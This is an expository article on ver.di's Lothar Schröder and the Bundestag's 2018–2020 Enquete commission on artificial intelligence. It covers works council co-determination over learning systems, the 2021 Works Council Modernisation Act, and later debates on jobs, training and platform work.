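# Lothar Schröder of ver.di and the Bundestag's Enquete commission on artificial intelligence, 2018–2020

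## The commission and Schröder's seat on it

The Enquete commission on artificial intelligence was a temporary advisory body of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament. Between September 2018 and October 2020, its 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts studied how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect the economy, the state and working life, and recommended what the legislature should do. Lothar Schröder was one of the experts. He came from ver.di, the German services union, which has about two million members in fields including nursing, retail, telecommunications and public administration. ver.di's many demands on AI included a special law on employee data, a legal right to lifelong further training and the earliest possible involvement of employees' representatives. Schröder's seat gave the union a part in writing the commission's recommendations, though how much influence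 that brought depends largely on how such a commission works.

### A body that can only advise

The Bundestag sets up an Enquete commission to prepare decisions on a large and complicated subject, and under its rules of procedure it must do so if a quarter of its members demand it. The parliamentary groups agree on the commission's members. If they cannot agree, each group names members in proportion to its strength. The experts they nominate are full voting members. The commission cannot make law. It submits a report to the Bundestag, and neither parliament nor the government has to act on its recommendations.

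On 28 June 2018, the Bundestag approved a motion by the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the liberal FDP and the left-wing Die Linke to set up the AI commission. Under the founding resolution, as quoted in a parliamentary question (Bundestag, 2020), the commission was to draw up concrete proposals for political decision-makers and identify what the state needed to do nationally, in Europe and internationally.

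The Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018) shows that work came up repeatedly in the debate that day. René Röspel of the SPD expected a number of jobs to disappear, for example through autonomous driving, and said politicians had to make sure that the benefits of AI reached society reasonably evenly. He also doubted that two years would be enough for the largest question, what standing society would give people relative to machines. Jessica Tatti of Die Linke called for effective further training and wanted the commission to put the interests of employees and users ahead of those of large corporations. Both later sat with Schröder in the project group on work.

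Mario Mieruch, who belonged to no parliamentary group, was more sceptical. Another Enquete commission, on the internet, had finished its work five years earlier. Mieruch said, without naming anyone, that its experts still complained that almost none of their proposals had led to political decisions. Schröder had been a member of that commission, so the warning applied directly to what ver.di could hope for this time.

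Tankred Schipanski of the CDU/CSU told the Bundestag that the government would present its own AI strategy that autumn. He saw no harm in this, since the results could feed into the commission's work. The same four groups also proposed a second commission, on vocational training in the digital world of work, in *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018). Either commission could therefore take up this subject, which was one of ver.di's main concerns.

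The AI commission first met on 27 September 2018, with the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, present, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). Passages in a selection of labour-related texts by Schröder and Röspel (2020) show that the commission limited its subject early in its final report. It concentrated on "weak" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks that were already in use or that companies could realistically introduce within a few years, and above all on systems that learn from data and keep adapting in operation. The members left aside machines with general human abilities, which they thought very unlikely in the short or medium term.

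### ver.di, works councils and Schröder's earlier work

Much of what ver.di wanted depended on works councils, which have no close counterpart in Britain or the United States. A company's employees elect a works council (*Betriebsrat*) to represent them to the employer. It is legally separate from the unions, although many of its members belong to one, and it may not call a strike. Under the Works Constitution Act (*Betriebsverfassungsgesetz*), the employer only has to inform or consult the council on some matters but needs its agreement on others, which is called co-determination (*Mitbestimmung*). If the two sides cannot agree on a matter subject to co-determination, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. For software the most important provision is section 87(1) no. 6, which covers technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance.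 In *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), the employers' association Südwesttextil advises its members that this provision covers any AI system with which they could even theoretically monitor staff, so introducing and using AI normally requires the works council's agreement. It notes one exception, a case in which the Hamburg labour court saw no right of co-determination because employees were using ChatGPT through private accounts.

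Employers and unions disagree about how this affects innovation. In a statement on a government bill to amend the Act, the BDA, the confederation of German employers' associations, objected that a mere software update could lead to months of talks with the works council, followed by proceedings before the conciliation board. Schröder had argued nearly the opposite before the AI commission existed. On ver.di's federal board, he was responsible for the union's telecommunications and information technology section and for a department called "Innovation and Good Work". In that capacity, Schröder (2017) argued in *Bilanz und Perspektiven der Forschungs- und Innovationsförderung in Deutschland*, a statement for a hearing of the Bundestag's research committee, that employees who are worried by innovation will obstruct it. On this view, new technology can work only if employees have job security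 and a say in the changes.

He supported this with ver.di's regular survey of works councils and their public-sector equivalents in the service industries. Of those who answered, 76% expected digitalisation to increase the need for innovation, 91% said their workplaces lacked the time for it, and 57% saw a growing risk to personality rights, which in German law protect a person's privacy, dignity and control over their own data. He also cited a ver.di study in which employees reported less strain from digitalisation where they could influence how it happened. The surveys are useful evidence of what employees' representatives were worried about, but weaker evidence for the causal claim, because workplaces that give employees a say may well be better places to work in other respects, and because ver.di ran both surveys and had a stake in the answer.

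Based on these findings, Schröder demanded that co-determination give works councils rights over the amount of work and comprehensive influence on the protection of personality rights. He also wanted the state to resume basic funding for technology advice centres, because employees' representatives in medium-sized companies had too little access to expert help. All three ideas reappear in the project group's 2020 summary as part of a larger reform of works council rights, though the group only suggested looking into funding for the advice centres.

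Schröder had also worked in an earlier Enquete commission, on the internet and digital society, which the Bundestag set up on 4 March 2010. It had 17 members of parliament and 17 experts, and its final report was the *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013). *Deutsche Netzpolitik*, an article from FIfF, an association of computer professionals, puts the commission's output at some 2,000 pages and 400 recommendations. Schröder had a vote in two of its project groups. The Bundestag's membership list *Projektgruppe Wirtschaft, Arbeit, Green IT* includes him in the group on the economy and work, which Annette Mühlberg, also of ver.di, chaired. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe Datenschutz, Persönlichkeitsrechte* includes him in the group on data protection and personality rights. Bernhard Rohleder, the chief executive of Bitkom, the association of Germany's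 digital industry, sat in both groups with him.

On 11 September 2018 the SPD group presented its four experts for the new commission. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018) describes Schröder as a member of ver.di's federal board. The other three were Sami Haddadin, a robotics researcher at the Technical University of Munich; Lena-Sophie Müller of D21, a network for the digital society; and Jan Kuhlen, a lawyer from D64, a think tank on digital policy. ver.di was not entitled to a seat and had one only because the SPD chose Schröder.

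Schröder left the union's board in September 2019, halfway through the commission's term, but kept his seat on the commission. The project group on work began the following month, so he was not a board member during its deliberations. He continued to speak for the union. In 2020, he and Röspel described his role on the commission as that of a union representative, and a joint publication of IBM and ver.di from December 2020 still gave his affiliation as ver.di.

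### The project group on work

The commission divided most of its work among six project groups, covering the economy; the state; health; work, education and research; mobility; and media. Schröder belonged to two of them, the group on the economy and the group on work, education and research, according to the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), which lists the members as of 12 June 2020. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU chaired the group on the economy. Röspel, who also led the SPD's members in the commission, chaired the group on work, education and research, which had the following members.

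| Nominating group | Members of parliament | Expert members | Deputies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Marc Biadacz, Jana Schimke, Andreas Steier | Susanne Dehmel, Antonio Krüger | Claudia Schmidtke |
| SPD | René Röspel (chair) | Sami Haddadin, Lothar Schröder | Daniela Kolbe |
| AfD | Jörg Schneider | Boris Hollas | none |
| FDP | none | Andrea Martin | Carl-Julius Cronenberg |
| Die Linke | Jessica Tatti | none | Florian Butollo |
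| Greens | Anna Christmann | none | Danyal Bayaz |

Two of the expert members came from business: Susanne Dehmel, who belonged to Bitkom's management, as the title page of Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) shows, and Andrea Martin, who worked for IBM. The SPD, Die Linke and the Greens, the groups most likely to support a union, held five of the 13 full seats. Schröder and the social democratic chair could steer the discussion, but if members voted with the group that had nominated them, a passage that ver.di liked needed at least two more votes from the CDU/CSU, the FDP or the right-wing AfD.

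Schröder and business could agree, at least on general principles. Martin and Schröder wrote a short chapter on the commission for the IBM and ver.di publication *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Fregin, Levels and colleagues, 2020). They agreed that AI must not override people's authority to decide, that politicians should promote AI that users can understand and trust, and that employers and employees should address fears together before a company introduces a system. They also wanted the government to carry out its 2018 strategy and measure the results. The chapter does not mention new rights for works councils, on which one would expect an IBM manager and a trade unionist to disagree.

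### From draft to final report

The groups on the economy, the state and health worked first. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), dated 18 December 2019, summarizes the economic group's results. In a footnote, an unnamed minority objected that the state should promote only AI that serves the common good, not AI as such. Two days later the Bundestag debated an interim report. Bitkom (2019) responded that politicians should start carrying out the proposals the next day and not wait until the commission had written down all its clever thoughts.

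In the second round, the group on work, education and research sat from October 2019 to June 2020 and heard outside specialists as well as its own members. On 13 January 2020 it heard Sascha Stowasser of the Institute of Applied Industrial Engineering and Ergonomics. He considered existing occupational safety law sufficient for AI but wanted updated technical rules for devices such as data glasses and smartwatches. In its summary of 7 September 2020, which the Bundestag published, the group explicitly attributed this assessment to one expert and did not adopt it.

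The group admitted that nine months were too short for the subject. It managed only a preliminary discussion of the future of social security and suggested that another body take this up after the commission ended. This was a gap for ver.di, because the union wanted the operators of online work platforms to pay into the statutory social insurance system. Röspel's worry in June 2018 about the two-year limit proved justified, at least on this topic.

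The commission released the summary on work on 25 September 2020, together with those on mobility and media, as the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020) announced. Three days later it held a public event with a live broadcast, and viewers could send in questions online; the programme is in the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020). According to a note on its first page, the summary gives the position of the majority of the group, and dissenting votes would follow only with the final report. Readers in September therefore could not see who opposed it. The summary also does not identify who first proposed its recommendations, so a match with a ver.di demand shows that a majority of the group supported the demand, but does not prove that Schröder wrote the passage.

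The project groups passed their texts to the full commission, which combined them with a general report on shared topics such as data, discrimination, law, ethics and research. Members who rejected a joint passage, or wanted to add to it, could then attach a signed dissenting vote. According to Schröder and Röspel, the commission and its project groups held 94 sessions in all. The commission handed over the final report on 28 October 2020 as Bundestag printed paper 19/23700. It runs to about 800 pages, and chapter C.V covers work, education and research. Röspel said in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that the members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled for two years. Achim Berg, the president of Bitkom (2020), praised the report as a reference work of lasting value. Schröder and Röspel thought hardly anyone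 could keep track of so much material, and within weeks they compiled a reading edition for trade unionists.

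## Co-determination over systems that keep learning

The commission's main argument about employees' rights, on pages 326 to 331 of the final report, concerns what happens after a company has started using an AI system. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the provision on technical devices that monitor staff, dates from 1972, when a typical device was a machine that recorded working time or output. Before the machine went into use, the employer and the works council agreed on what it would record and who could read the records. They could rely on that agreement for years because the machine stayed the same.

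A learning system can change while everything in such an agreement remains true. The company may still collect the same data and give the same managers access to it, but after retraining on newer data the system may rank employees or assign work differently. In a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprinted, the commission concluded that a culture of co-determination centred on the introduction of equipment does not suit learning machines. It wanted employers and works councils to make agreements that let them follow a system for as long as the company uses it. The commission drew on more than the unions for this view, quoting the association of Germany's TÜV companies, which inspect and certify technical equipment, as wanting works councils to accompany data-processing systems permanently instead of deciding at single points.

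This works better as a criticism of practice than of the statute. Section 87(1) no. 6 already covers both the introduction and the use of monitoring equipment, as the commission acknowledged a few pages later. A works council can therefore insist on regular reviews when it first negotiates, and the BDA's complaint that a mere software update can lead to months of talks suggests that the right already affects employers long after a launch. However, the provision gives the council no say over changes unrelated to monitoring. How a system learns also matters. Instead of letting a model adapt in operation, a supplier can freeze it and replace it with a retrained version every few months, which gives the two sides an obvious date for new talks.

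The Greens also made this argument in a Bundestag motion of 28 January 2020, which said that co-determination had originally dealt with the introduction of equipment that stayed unchanged for long periods. The commission's final report came nine months later and contains almost the same sentence. The project group on work, which included Anna Christmann of the Greens, was about halfway through its meetings in January, so the wording could have come from either the motion or the group's work.

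### The survey and the Amazon hearing

The commission used a 2019 ver.di survey to show that works councils become involved too late. The survey appears to be the union's *Innovationsbarometer* for that year. *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für die Mitbestimmung* (Müller 2023) presented results from the *Innovationsbarometer* on AI in the service sector. Nadine Müller heads Schröder's former department at ver.di. The respondents, who were members of works councils and of staff councils (the public-sector equivalent), reported the following involvement in their employers' AI projects.

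| Stage | Fully involved | Partly involved | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 9% | 23% | 32% |
| Introduction | 23% | 33% | 56% |
| Use | 15% | 29% | 44% |

In addition, 88% said they needed more and stronger rights over the design of work when their employer planned to use AI.

The pattern fits the commission's argument. Involvement was highest at the introduction, fell once the system was running, and was lowest during planning, when the employer sets the goals. But the commission printed the percentages without the number of respondents, so readers cannot tell how much chance affected the results. That number could be small for questions about actual AI projects, since the project group put the share of German companies using AI in 2020 at only 6%. As with the surveys that Schröder cited in 2017, ver.di had a stake in the answers. The 88% therefore shows what employees' representatives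 wanted, but not whether the law gave them too little or whether employers were ignoring existing duties, such as the duty under section 90 to inform the works council in good time about planned technical systems.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung*, Köhne, von Richthofen and Send (2023) found that works councils struggled because they had no clear definition of AI, received too little information and could not foresee a system's effects. If nobody can foresee the effects, an agreement made before the launch will probably miss some of them.

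The commission also heard a German works council member from Amazon, but its account gives neither the person's name nor the date. Members concluded that power is very unequal when a global American company designs AI applications and a local works council has to respond. They also noted that European works councils, which represent a multinational's employees across several countries, have a right to be heard but cannot set binding rules. The commission therefore wanted to update the rules on cross-border co-determination. The testimony reflects one person's experience at one employer, and it is more relevant to where companies make decisions than to learning systems. Even a works council with strong rights against local management may achieve little if local management cannot change the software.

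### Eight elements of an "update"

The project group on the economy had called for an "update" of co-determination that would develop the existing balance between employees' rights and property rights. The group on work endorsed this and set out eight elements that, in its words, still had to be made precise. Employees and their representatives should:

1. help to shape a system's goals and configuration, and later its evaluation, operation and further development, whether or not it uses personal data;
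2. have a right of co-determination and a right of initiative on further training, so that a works council could put forward measures itself;
3. have effective co-determination in protecting all personality rights under the constitution;
4. be able to rely on technology assessments, quality criteria, certificates, audits and the work of the government's AI observatory;
5. have rights suited to continuing change, and be able to hold works council meetings by video, vote electronically and contact employees electronically;
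6. have more influence on where the company locates production and services, because employees are tied to a place and AI systems are not;
7. have influence on the amount and intensity of work that results from the way people and machines work together;
8. have easy access to training and advice, including outside experts paid for by the employer or the state.

Giving works councils a say over a system's goals, whether or not it processes personal data, would change the law most, because that say would no longer depend on whether the employer could use the system to monitor staff. Even in the Hamburg case about private ChatGPT accounts, the works council could then have discussed what the employer wanted to achieve with the tool. The DGB, ver.di's confederation, had promoted a similar idea in March 2020 under the name "Gute Arbeit by design" (good work by design). It wanted employees' interests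 to shape a system from the concept stage, before a company buys or builds it.

The project group's September summary, published by the Bundestag, contained six of the eight elements. It left out those on digital works council meetings and on the location of work, as well as the words about personal data. These omissions included the most far-reaching part of the proposal, though the group may simply have been shortening its text.

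Works councils already had a limited right of initiative on training. Under section 97(2), they can demand it only if the employer changes the work so much that employees' skills are no longer sufficient. The commission wanted a right without that condition, so that a council could act before skills became outdated. It pointed out that works councils in half of the companies covered by IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, complained of a lack of systematic personnel planning. The commission saw a similar mismatch on personality rights, because section 75 obliges the works council to protect employees' free development but gives it no effective means of taking the initiative.

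The influence on workload that Schröder had demanded in 2017 would reach further into management. An employer must consult the works council about personnel planning but normally decides alone how many people to employ. The commission did not say how far the new influence should go. Effectively "shaping" a system's goals could mean having a veto, having a right to call the conciliation board, or having a serious discussion. This vagueness probably made the list easier to agree on, but whoever drafted a bill would have to settle the hardest dispute.

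### A framework agreement, and an example

The commission also wanted employers and works councils to reach agreement faster. It suggested that they first sign a framework agreement containing general principles, then a shorter agreement for each application. The framework would settle recurring questions, such as who may see a system's input data and results, who knows the algorithm, and how the company ensures that the system is robust, explainable and free of discrimination. If an application met these principles, the shorter agreement would not have to deal with them again. The commission recommended tests, pilot agreements and joint learning laboratories for the first introduction of a system.

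Müller described a comparable 2022 arrangement at Deutsche Telekom. It provides for a standard procedure, with closer supervision of critical systems. An expert group with equal numbers from both sides develops a model for assessing risks and recommends ways to limit them.

Suppose a call centre introduces a learning system to plan shifts and retrains it every month. The system uses individual employees' log-in times and call lengths, so the employer needs the works council's agreement under section 87(1) no. 6. Under no. 2, the council also has a say over when shifts begin and end. Before the launch, the two sides agree on which data the system may use and who may see them, and they prohibit rankings of individuals.

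Six months later, the system has learned to put the fastest employees on Monday mornings. It now schedules 40 people instead of 44 for 440 calls an hour, so each takes 11 calls an hour instead of 10. The company has kept to the agreement on data. The works council can object to particular shift times, but it cannot decide that the company needs four more people or that the system should be optimized for something other than low costs. Unless the agreement includes a review clause, the council must first argue that the retrained system requires new negotiations.

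Under the recommended rights, the council would have taken part in setting the goal and might have asked for a limit of 10 calls an hour. It could raise the extra calls as a question of workload, propose training for slower employees and bring in an expert at the employer's expense to find out why the system favours certain people. If a framework agreement already covered data and explainability, the agreement on shift planning might contain only the limit on calls, review dates and a rule for suspending the system. The recommended rights would make an even greater difference if the system used only anonymous call volumes, because the existing right under Section 87(1) no. 6 might then not apply, and the council would have a say over shift times but not over the system's design.

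### Trust and delay

Business representatives could point to another part of the same report, a table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and risks. The commission listed strong co-determination there as a strength, because it can help employees to trust AI and companies to comply with the law. It also listed co-determination as a risk, because a works council's say over new systems can delay progress and innovation. In each entry, the commission acknowledged the opposite effect in brackets.

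In its chapter on co-determination, the commission supported the claim about trust with quotations from the government's AI strategy and from occupational scientists. A comparison of companies with and without early involvement would have been more useful for both this claim and the one about delay. The proposed framework agreement would preserve the council's rights and spare the employer a full negotiation for every application. Some members still recorded dissenting votes on co-determination.

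### The Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021

The federal government presented its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (2021), on 1 April 2021, five months after the final report. In its reasons for the bill, the government referred to its own AI strategy of November 2018 and to an agreement in the national strategy on further training, so the plans originated before the commission's recommendations. The Works Council Modernisation Act (*Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*) came into force on 18 June 2021 and mentions AI in its changes to three sections of the Works Constitution Act.

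Section 80(3) allows a works council to call in an expert when this is necessary for its work. Since 2021, an expert automatically counts as necessary if the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, though the council must still agree with the employer on the person, the subject and the fee. The two sides can also appoint a permanent expert. Because the employer pays, this comes close to what the commission had recommended.

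The change to section 90 is smaller. Employers already had to inform and consult works councils about planned working procedures and processes, and the Bundestag added the words "including the use of artificial intelligence". This removes a possible excuse for informing the council late, but the council still cannot block the plan. Section 95 requires the works council's consent to guidelines for selecting people for recruitment, transfer or dismissal. The new paragraph 2a clarifies that the employer also needs this consent when AI draws up the guidelines.

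Two other changes matched parts of the commission's list without mentioning AI. Works councils may now hold meetings by video or telephone under certain conditions. If an employer and works council cannot agree on training, either can ask the conciliation board to mediate, but the board cannot impose a result. Kummert, a lawyer who advises works councils, had told the Bundestag in May 2021 that the bill lacked a right of initiative on training that was not subject to the conditions in section 97(2), but the Bundestag did not add one. It also left section 87(1) no. 6 unchanged and created no general right to influence an AI system's goals or the resulting workload. The new rules also did not apply to staff councils in public administration, where ver.di has many members, because separate federal and state laws govern these councils.

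ver.di was disappointed. Müller objected that the Act made it easier to bring in experts only on AI, although the union had asked for easier access to experts generally during the labour ministry's earlier consultation on the future of work. She also missed a binding "procedural" right of co-determination covering the whole process, which was the union's answer to systems that keep changing. The DGB welcomed some of the amendments but did not consider the Act a comprehensive reform. The employers wanted something else altogether. In the BDA's *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (2021), they called for deadlines by which employers and works councils would have to reach decisions. Their model was a rule on company restructuring, in force from 1996 to 1998, that allowed at most three months, including the conciliation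 board's proceedings.

### Courts, reform proposals and company agreements since then

Because the Bundestag did not change section 87(1) no. 6, courts still have to apply a provision from 1972 to AI. The Hamburg decision of January 2024 marks one limit of the works council's rights. In November 2025, the employers' association Südwesttextil wanted the legislature to narrow the provision and add a threshold, so that minor cases would no longer require the works council's agreement. It also wanted to change the rule on experts, which had been works councils' clearest gain in 2021.

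Bitkom likewise argued, in a statement written after the 2021 Act, that co-determination was stuck in the 1970s. The commission had said something similar about the law's industrial origins, but Bitkom drew a different conclusion, that a reform should speed up procedures and not delay new technology. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, supported the unions. In a resolution that did not change the law, the Bundesrat (2025) declared that the Works Constitution Act no longer gave works councils an adequate part in important decisions about a company's future and that the 2021 Act had been only a first step.

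In February 2026, the law professor Martina Benecke discussed co-determination over the introduction and design of AI systems at a labour law conference in Berlin (outline in Benecke 2026, *Rechtspolitische Vorschläge zur Weiterentwicklung des BetrVG*). The same month, the DGB confederation called for clear new rules on AI at work, including on co-determination, in its *einblick Sonderausgabe Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). More than five years after the final report, unions and employers agreed that the law was out of date but wanted to change it in opposite directions.

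Companies have meanwhile begun to make their own rules. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) shows that the number of companies reporting a works agreement on AI rose from 4 in a 2024 survey to 31 in a 2025 survey. The numbers are small, and a different mix of respondents could explain part of the rise. Guidance is also becoming easier to find. HUMAINE, a publicly funded research centre in Bochum, has published a model agreement with commentary, *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026). The business association Bitkom has published its own guide, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), which also covers a European initiative on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess employees.

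All of this depends on having a works council. For companies without one, the commission had suggested that industrial standards and the authorities for data protection and occupational safety could spread basic conditions for the use of AI. Co-determination is particularly lacking in young technology companies. *Stellungnahme DGB Bezirk NRW* (2026), which the DGB's regional branch wrote for a hearing of North Rhine-Westphalia's own Enquete commission on AI, calls the lack of co-determination in start-ups a serious deficit.

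## Jobs, working conditions, training and employee data

Stronger works councils alone would not help people whose jobs disappear, so ver.di also demanded that AI create more jobs than it destroyed. The commission judged the prospects for jobs by the learning systems of its time, which few companies had much experience with. In 2020, 6% of companies used AI and another 22% were testing it or planning to, according to the project group's summary published by the Bundestag. The commission also cited an economics ministry study in which 75% of companies considered AI irrelevant to them.

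This picture is out of date. General-purpose models now write text and software and carry out long tasks as agents. In 2025 the Federal Statistical Office found that 26% of German companies with at least ten employees used AI, while Bitkom, which surveys companies with at least 20, found that 36% did. Use remains uneven. According to DGB NRW, many small and medium-sized companies in North Rhine-Westphalia still have to digitise paper-based processes and clean up their data before they can use AI for tasks such as production planning.

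### Jobs

The commission admitted it had little evidence on employment. Existing studies measured automation indirectly, through industrial robots or information technology in general. Most of their data covered whole industries, so researchers could hardly see how individual companies changed their workforces or what happened to the people who left.

The commission first noted that earlier waves of automation had not caused large net losses of employment, because new jobs had always outnumbered the lost ones, although many people had to move into different work with different requirements. It then questioned this comparison, because earlier machines had mostly not replaced cognitive work, whereas AI might replace some of it, including planning and directing other people's work. The historical record is a weaker guide if AI affects the occupations into which people used to move.

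The commission's examples of exposed workers were bank and insurance staff who assess creditworthiness or claims, lorry drivers, and call-centre staff. It feared that some occupations would lose many jobs while employers in other fields searched desperately for skilled workers. An insurance clerk cannot simply become a nurse or an electrician. In the passages that Schröder and Röspel selected, the main test of a socially acceptable transition is whether Germany could replace hundreds of thousands of lost jobs with about as many in new fields. The commission thought an ageing population would make this easier. It also warned that AI's share in such changes is hard to isolate, as in the car industry, where digitalisation coincided with the move away from combustion engines.

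German research has since produced a similar picture. In November 2025, the Federal Employment Agency's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) and two partner institutes published a 15-year scenario in which wider use of AI adds 0.8 percentage points to annual economic growth. Total employment hardly changes, but about 1.6 million jobs are either lost or created. These results come from a model and would change with different assumptions about productivity. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Volkswirtschaftliche Effekte der KI*, which looks ten to 15 years ahead, warns that the evidence is highly uncertain because companies have not used AI for long.

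Companies were more pessimistic. In a June 2025 survey by the Munich-based ifo Institute, 27% expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years. The IAB scenario is still possible, since other companies may hire more people, but the survey suggests that job losses could be easier to see than job gains.

In a Bundestag committee report published in June 2026, Die Linke blamed AI for job cuts at many companies. Two months later the Wirtschaftsrat der CDU, a business association, argued in *Künstliche Intelligenz, digitale Wertschöpfung und die Zukunft der Lohnarbeit in Deutschland* (2026) that AI agents would do more than replace individual manual or standardised tasks. That strengthens the commission's objection about cognitive work. However, the IAB and ifo figures are projections and expectations, so they cannot show how many jobs AI has already eliminated.

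To get better data, the commission recommended special research programmes and monitoring of individual industries together with unions, business associations and research institutes. These were to add to the work of the labour ministry's AI observatory, which had existed since March 2020. According to the government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgemeinschaft* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), the observatory's staff study how AI affects productivity, the quality of work, skills and inequality, and develop practical aids such as guidelines for introducing AI and software for human oversight.

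The ministry department responsible for the observatory also runs two "AI studios", in Munich and Stuttgart, and two information vans. They reached more than 2,300 companies at 250 events in 2023 and 2024, a small share of Germany's more than three million companies. The department also commissions a long-term representative survey of what Germans think about AI at work, which will track whether people's fears are growing but won't measure job losses.

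### The "AI dividend" and a disputed levy

The project group on work also described how it would like working life to look in 2030. In this vision, AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed, workloads have fallen, and collective agreements cover more employees. Online platform workers can represent their interests collectively. Machines take over unpopular tasks such as travel expense claims, and the Federal Employment Agency uses AI to give career advice that does not reproduce traditional gender roles.

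Most employees with a collective agreement also have several extra days off a year, which the group called an "AI dividend". If AI allows someone who works 220 days a year to produce 2% more per hour, that person can produce the same amount in about four fewer days. But the employer could also use the gain for higher wages, lower prices, profits or a smaller workforce. The group assumed that by 2030 hardly anyone in politics would dispute using the gain for shorter hours and more time for clients, pupils and other people, but it did not explain how Germany would reach that agreement.

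In the vision, productivity gains from AI also help pay for social insurance. German employers and employees normally pay contributions based on wages, so a company that replaces staff with software pays less. A levy on value added (*Wertschöpfungsabgabe*) would instead depend on all the value a company adds to the materials and services it buys, including profits.

Suppose two companies each create €10 million of value added, but one pays €7 million in wages and the other only €3 million. If contributions are 20% of wages, the companies pay €1.4 million and €0.6 million. A 10% levy on value added would raise the same €2 million in total, but each company would pay €1 million. Supporters can argue that the levy keeps contributions stable as companies automate. Opponents can reply that it makes investment more expensive and so slows the growth that the "AI dividend" depends on. The commission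 could not agree on the levy and added a sentence to the vision saying so.

The project group on the economy had an even more optimistic vision, in which inequality of income and wealth had fallen by 2030. Both visions are best read as statements of what members wanted, since neither contains a calculation or a timetable. Elsewhere in its final report, the commission listed greater inequality among the risks of AI.

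### Workload, safety and personnel decisions

The commission considered work intensity a central question for people who keep their jobs. In a 2016 survey by the DGB confederation, 55% of employees said that digitalisation had increased their workload. No comparable survey on AI existed in 2020, but the commission saw several ways AI could have the same effect. It can speed up processes and help companies meet individual orders at short notice. Managers can use it to control performance more strictly, as some warehouse operators already did. If it takes over routine tasks, employees may be left with only the mentally demanding ones, without the easier work that gave them a rest.

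The commission did not treat digitalisation as the main problem. It cited a survey of works councils by the WSI, a research institute close to the unions, in which respondents mainly blamed understaffing, poor management, a growing number of orders and badly organised work. This is a useful check on the 55%, because one might expect such an institute to emphasise the dangers of technology. If the works councils were right, a limit on workload would have to cover staffing as well as software. The survey findings also showed that employees felt less strain when they had more freedom to decide where and when they worked.

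Experts disagreed about whether safety law was ready for AI. Sascha Stowasser, whose institute is backed by employers' associations in the metal and electrical industry, considered it sufficient because employers already have to carry out a risk assessment for every work process. Lars Adolph of the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health warned in December 2019 that AI systems could demand too much or too little of people's ability to process information, and called for adapted rules, standards and guidance. Stowasser also wanted to update the technical rules, which narrows the difference between them. In its final report the commission described existing safety law as a good basis for using AI and quoted Adolph's recommendation at length.

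The commission took a firmer position on personnel management, saying that employers must ensure that people continue to make personnel decisions. Employers must also not feed AI systems data that employees cannot consciously control, which would rule out, for example, judging applicants by involuntary facial movements. The commission said that employers and suppliers should ensure that the data are of high quality and exclude discrimination, and that the people affected should learn in advance which data a system uses, for what purpose and by what logic. The public would probably agree with the rule on human decisions. In a survey the commission cited, 53% of working people would let a computer decide on its own when checking spelling, but only 6% when preselecting job applicants.

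A "human decision" is harder to define. If software ranks 500 applications and a recruiter reads only the top ten, a person chooses the new employee but the software has rejected 490 people. The commission recognised the problem in its chapter on the state, noting that nobody knew how often officials would contradict an AI recommendation and calling for research. It did not account for this uncertainty in the rule on personnel decisions, for instance by requiring recruiters to look at a sample of rejected applications.

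The project group recommended that public administration use any time saved to strengthen understaffed departments and give people more advice. It said the main aim should be better service rather than fewer staff.

### Training, platform work and social insurance

The commission made its most far-reaching proposals on training. It wanted massive investment in education and further training, and thought policymakers should give adult training as much attention as apprenticeships and degrees. It said employers should pay for vocational training that meets their own needs. It wanted public programmes to be open to people whatever their current job, which matters most to those who need to leave a shrinking occupation. The commission also recommended a state learning platform with AI courses for different age groups and in different languages, and more support for older and low-skilled people,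 whom existing courses too rarely reached.

ver.di had asked for something stronger, a legal right to lifelong further training. A programme can close when its budget runs out, whereas an employee could enforce a right in court. The project group's summary contains no such individual right, only the works council's proposed right of initiative. The need for training is not in much doubt. In a submission published by the Landtag NRW, the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, union survey data from 2022 show that a clear majority of employees thought digitalisation was raising the demands on their knowledge and skills, especially in complex jobs. The commission also saw a risk in using AI to recommend courses. Poor recommendations could make employees less employable elsewhere and more dependent on their present company.

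Platform workers, such as couriers or online freelancers who find jobs through an app, often count as self-employed and so have less social protection. Ver.di wanted platform operators to pay contributions, but the commission recommended only examining whether there were suitable criteria for classifying vulnerable platform workers under social insurance law.

The European Union has since gone further with its 2024 directive on platform work, which requires member states to presume that a worker is an employee when the facts indicate direction and control by the platform, unless the platform can prove otherwise. The directive gave them until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. By August 2025, according to the Bundestag, the German labour ministry had consulted platforms, workers and researchers and written a draft.

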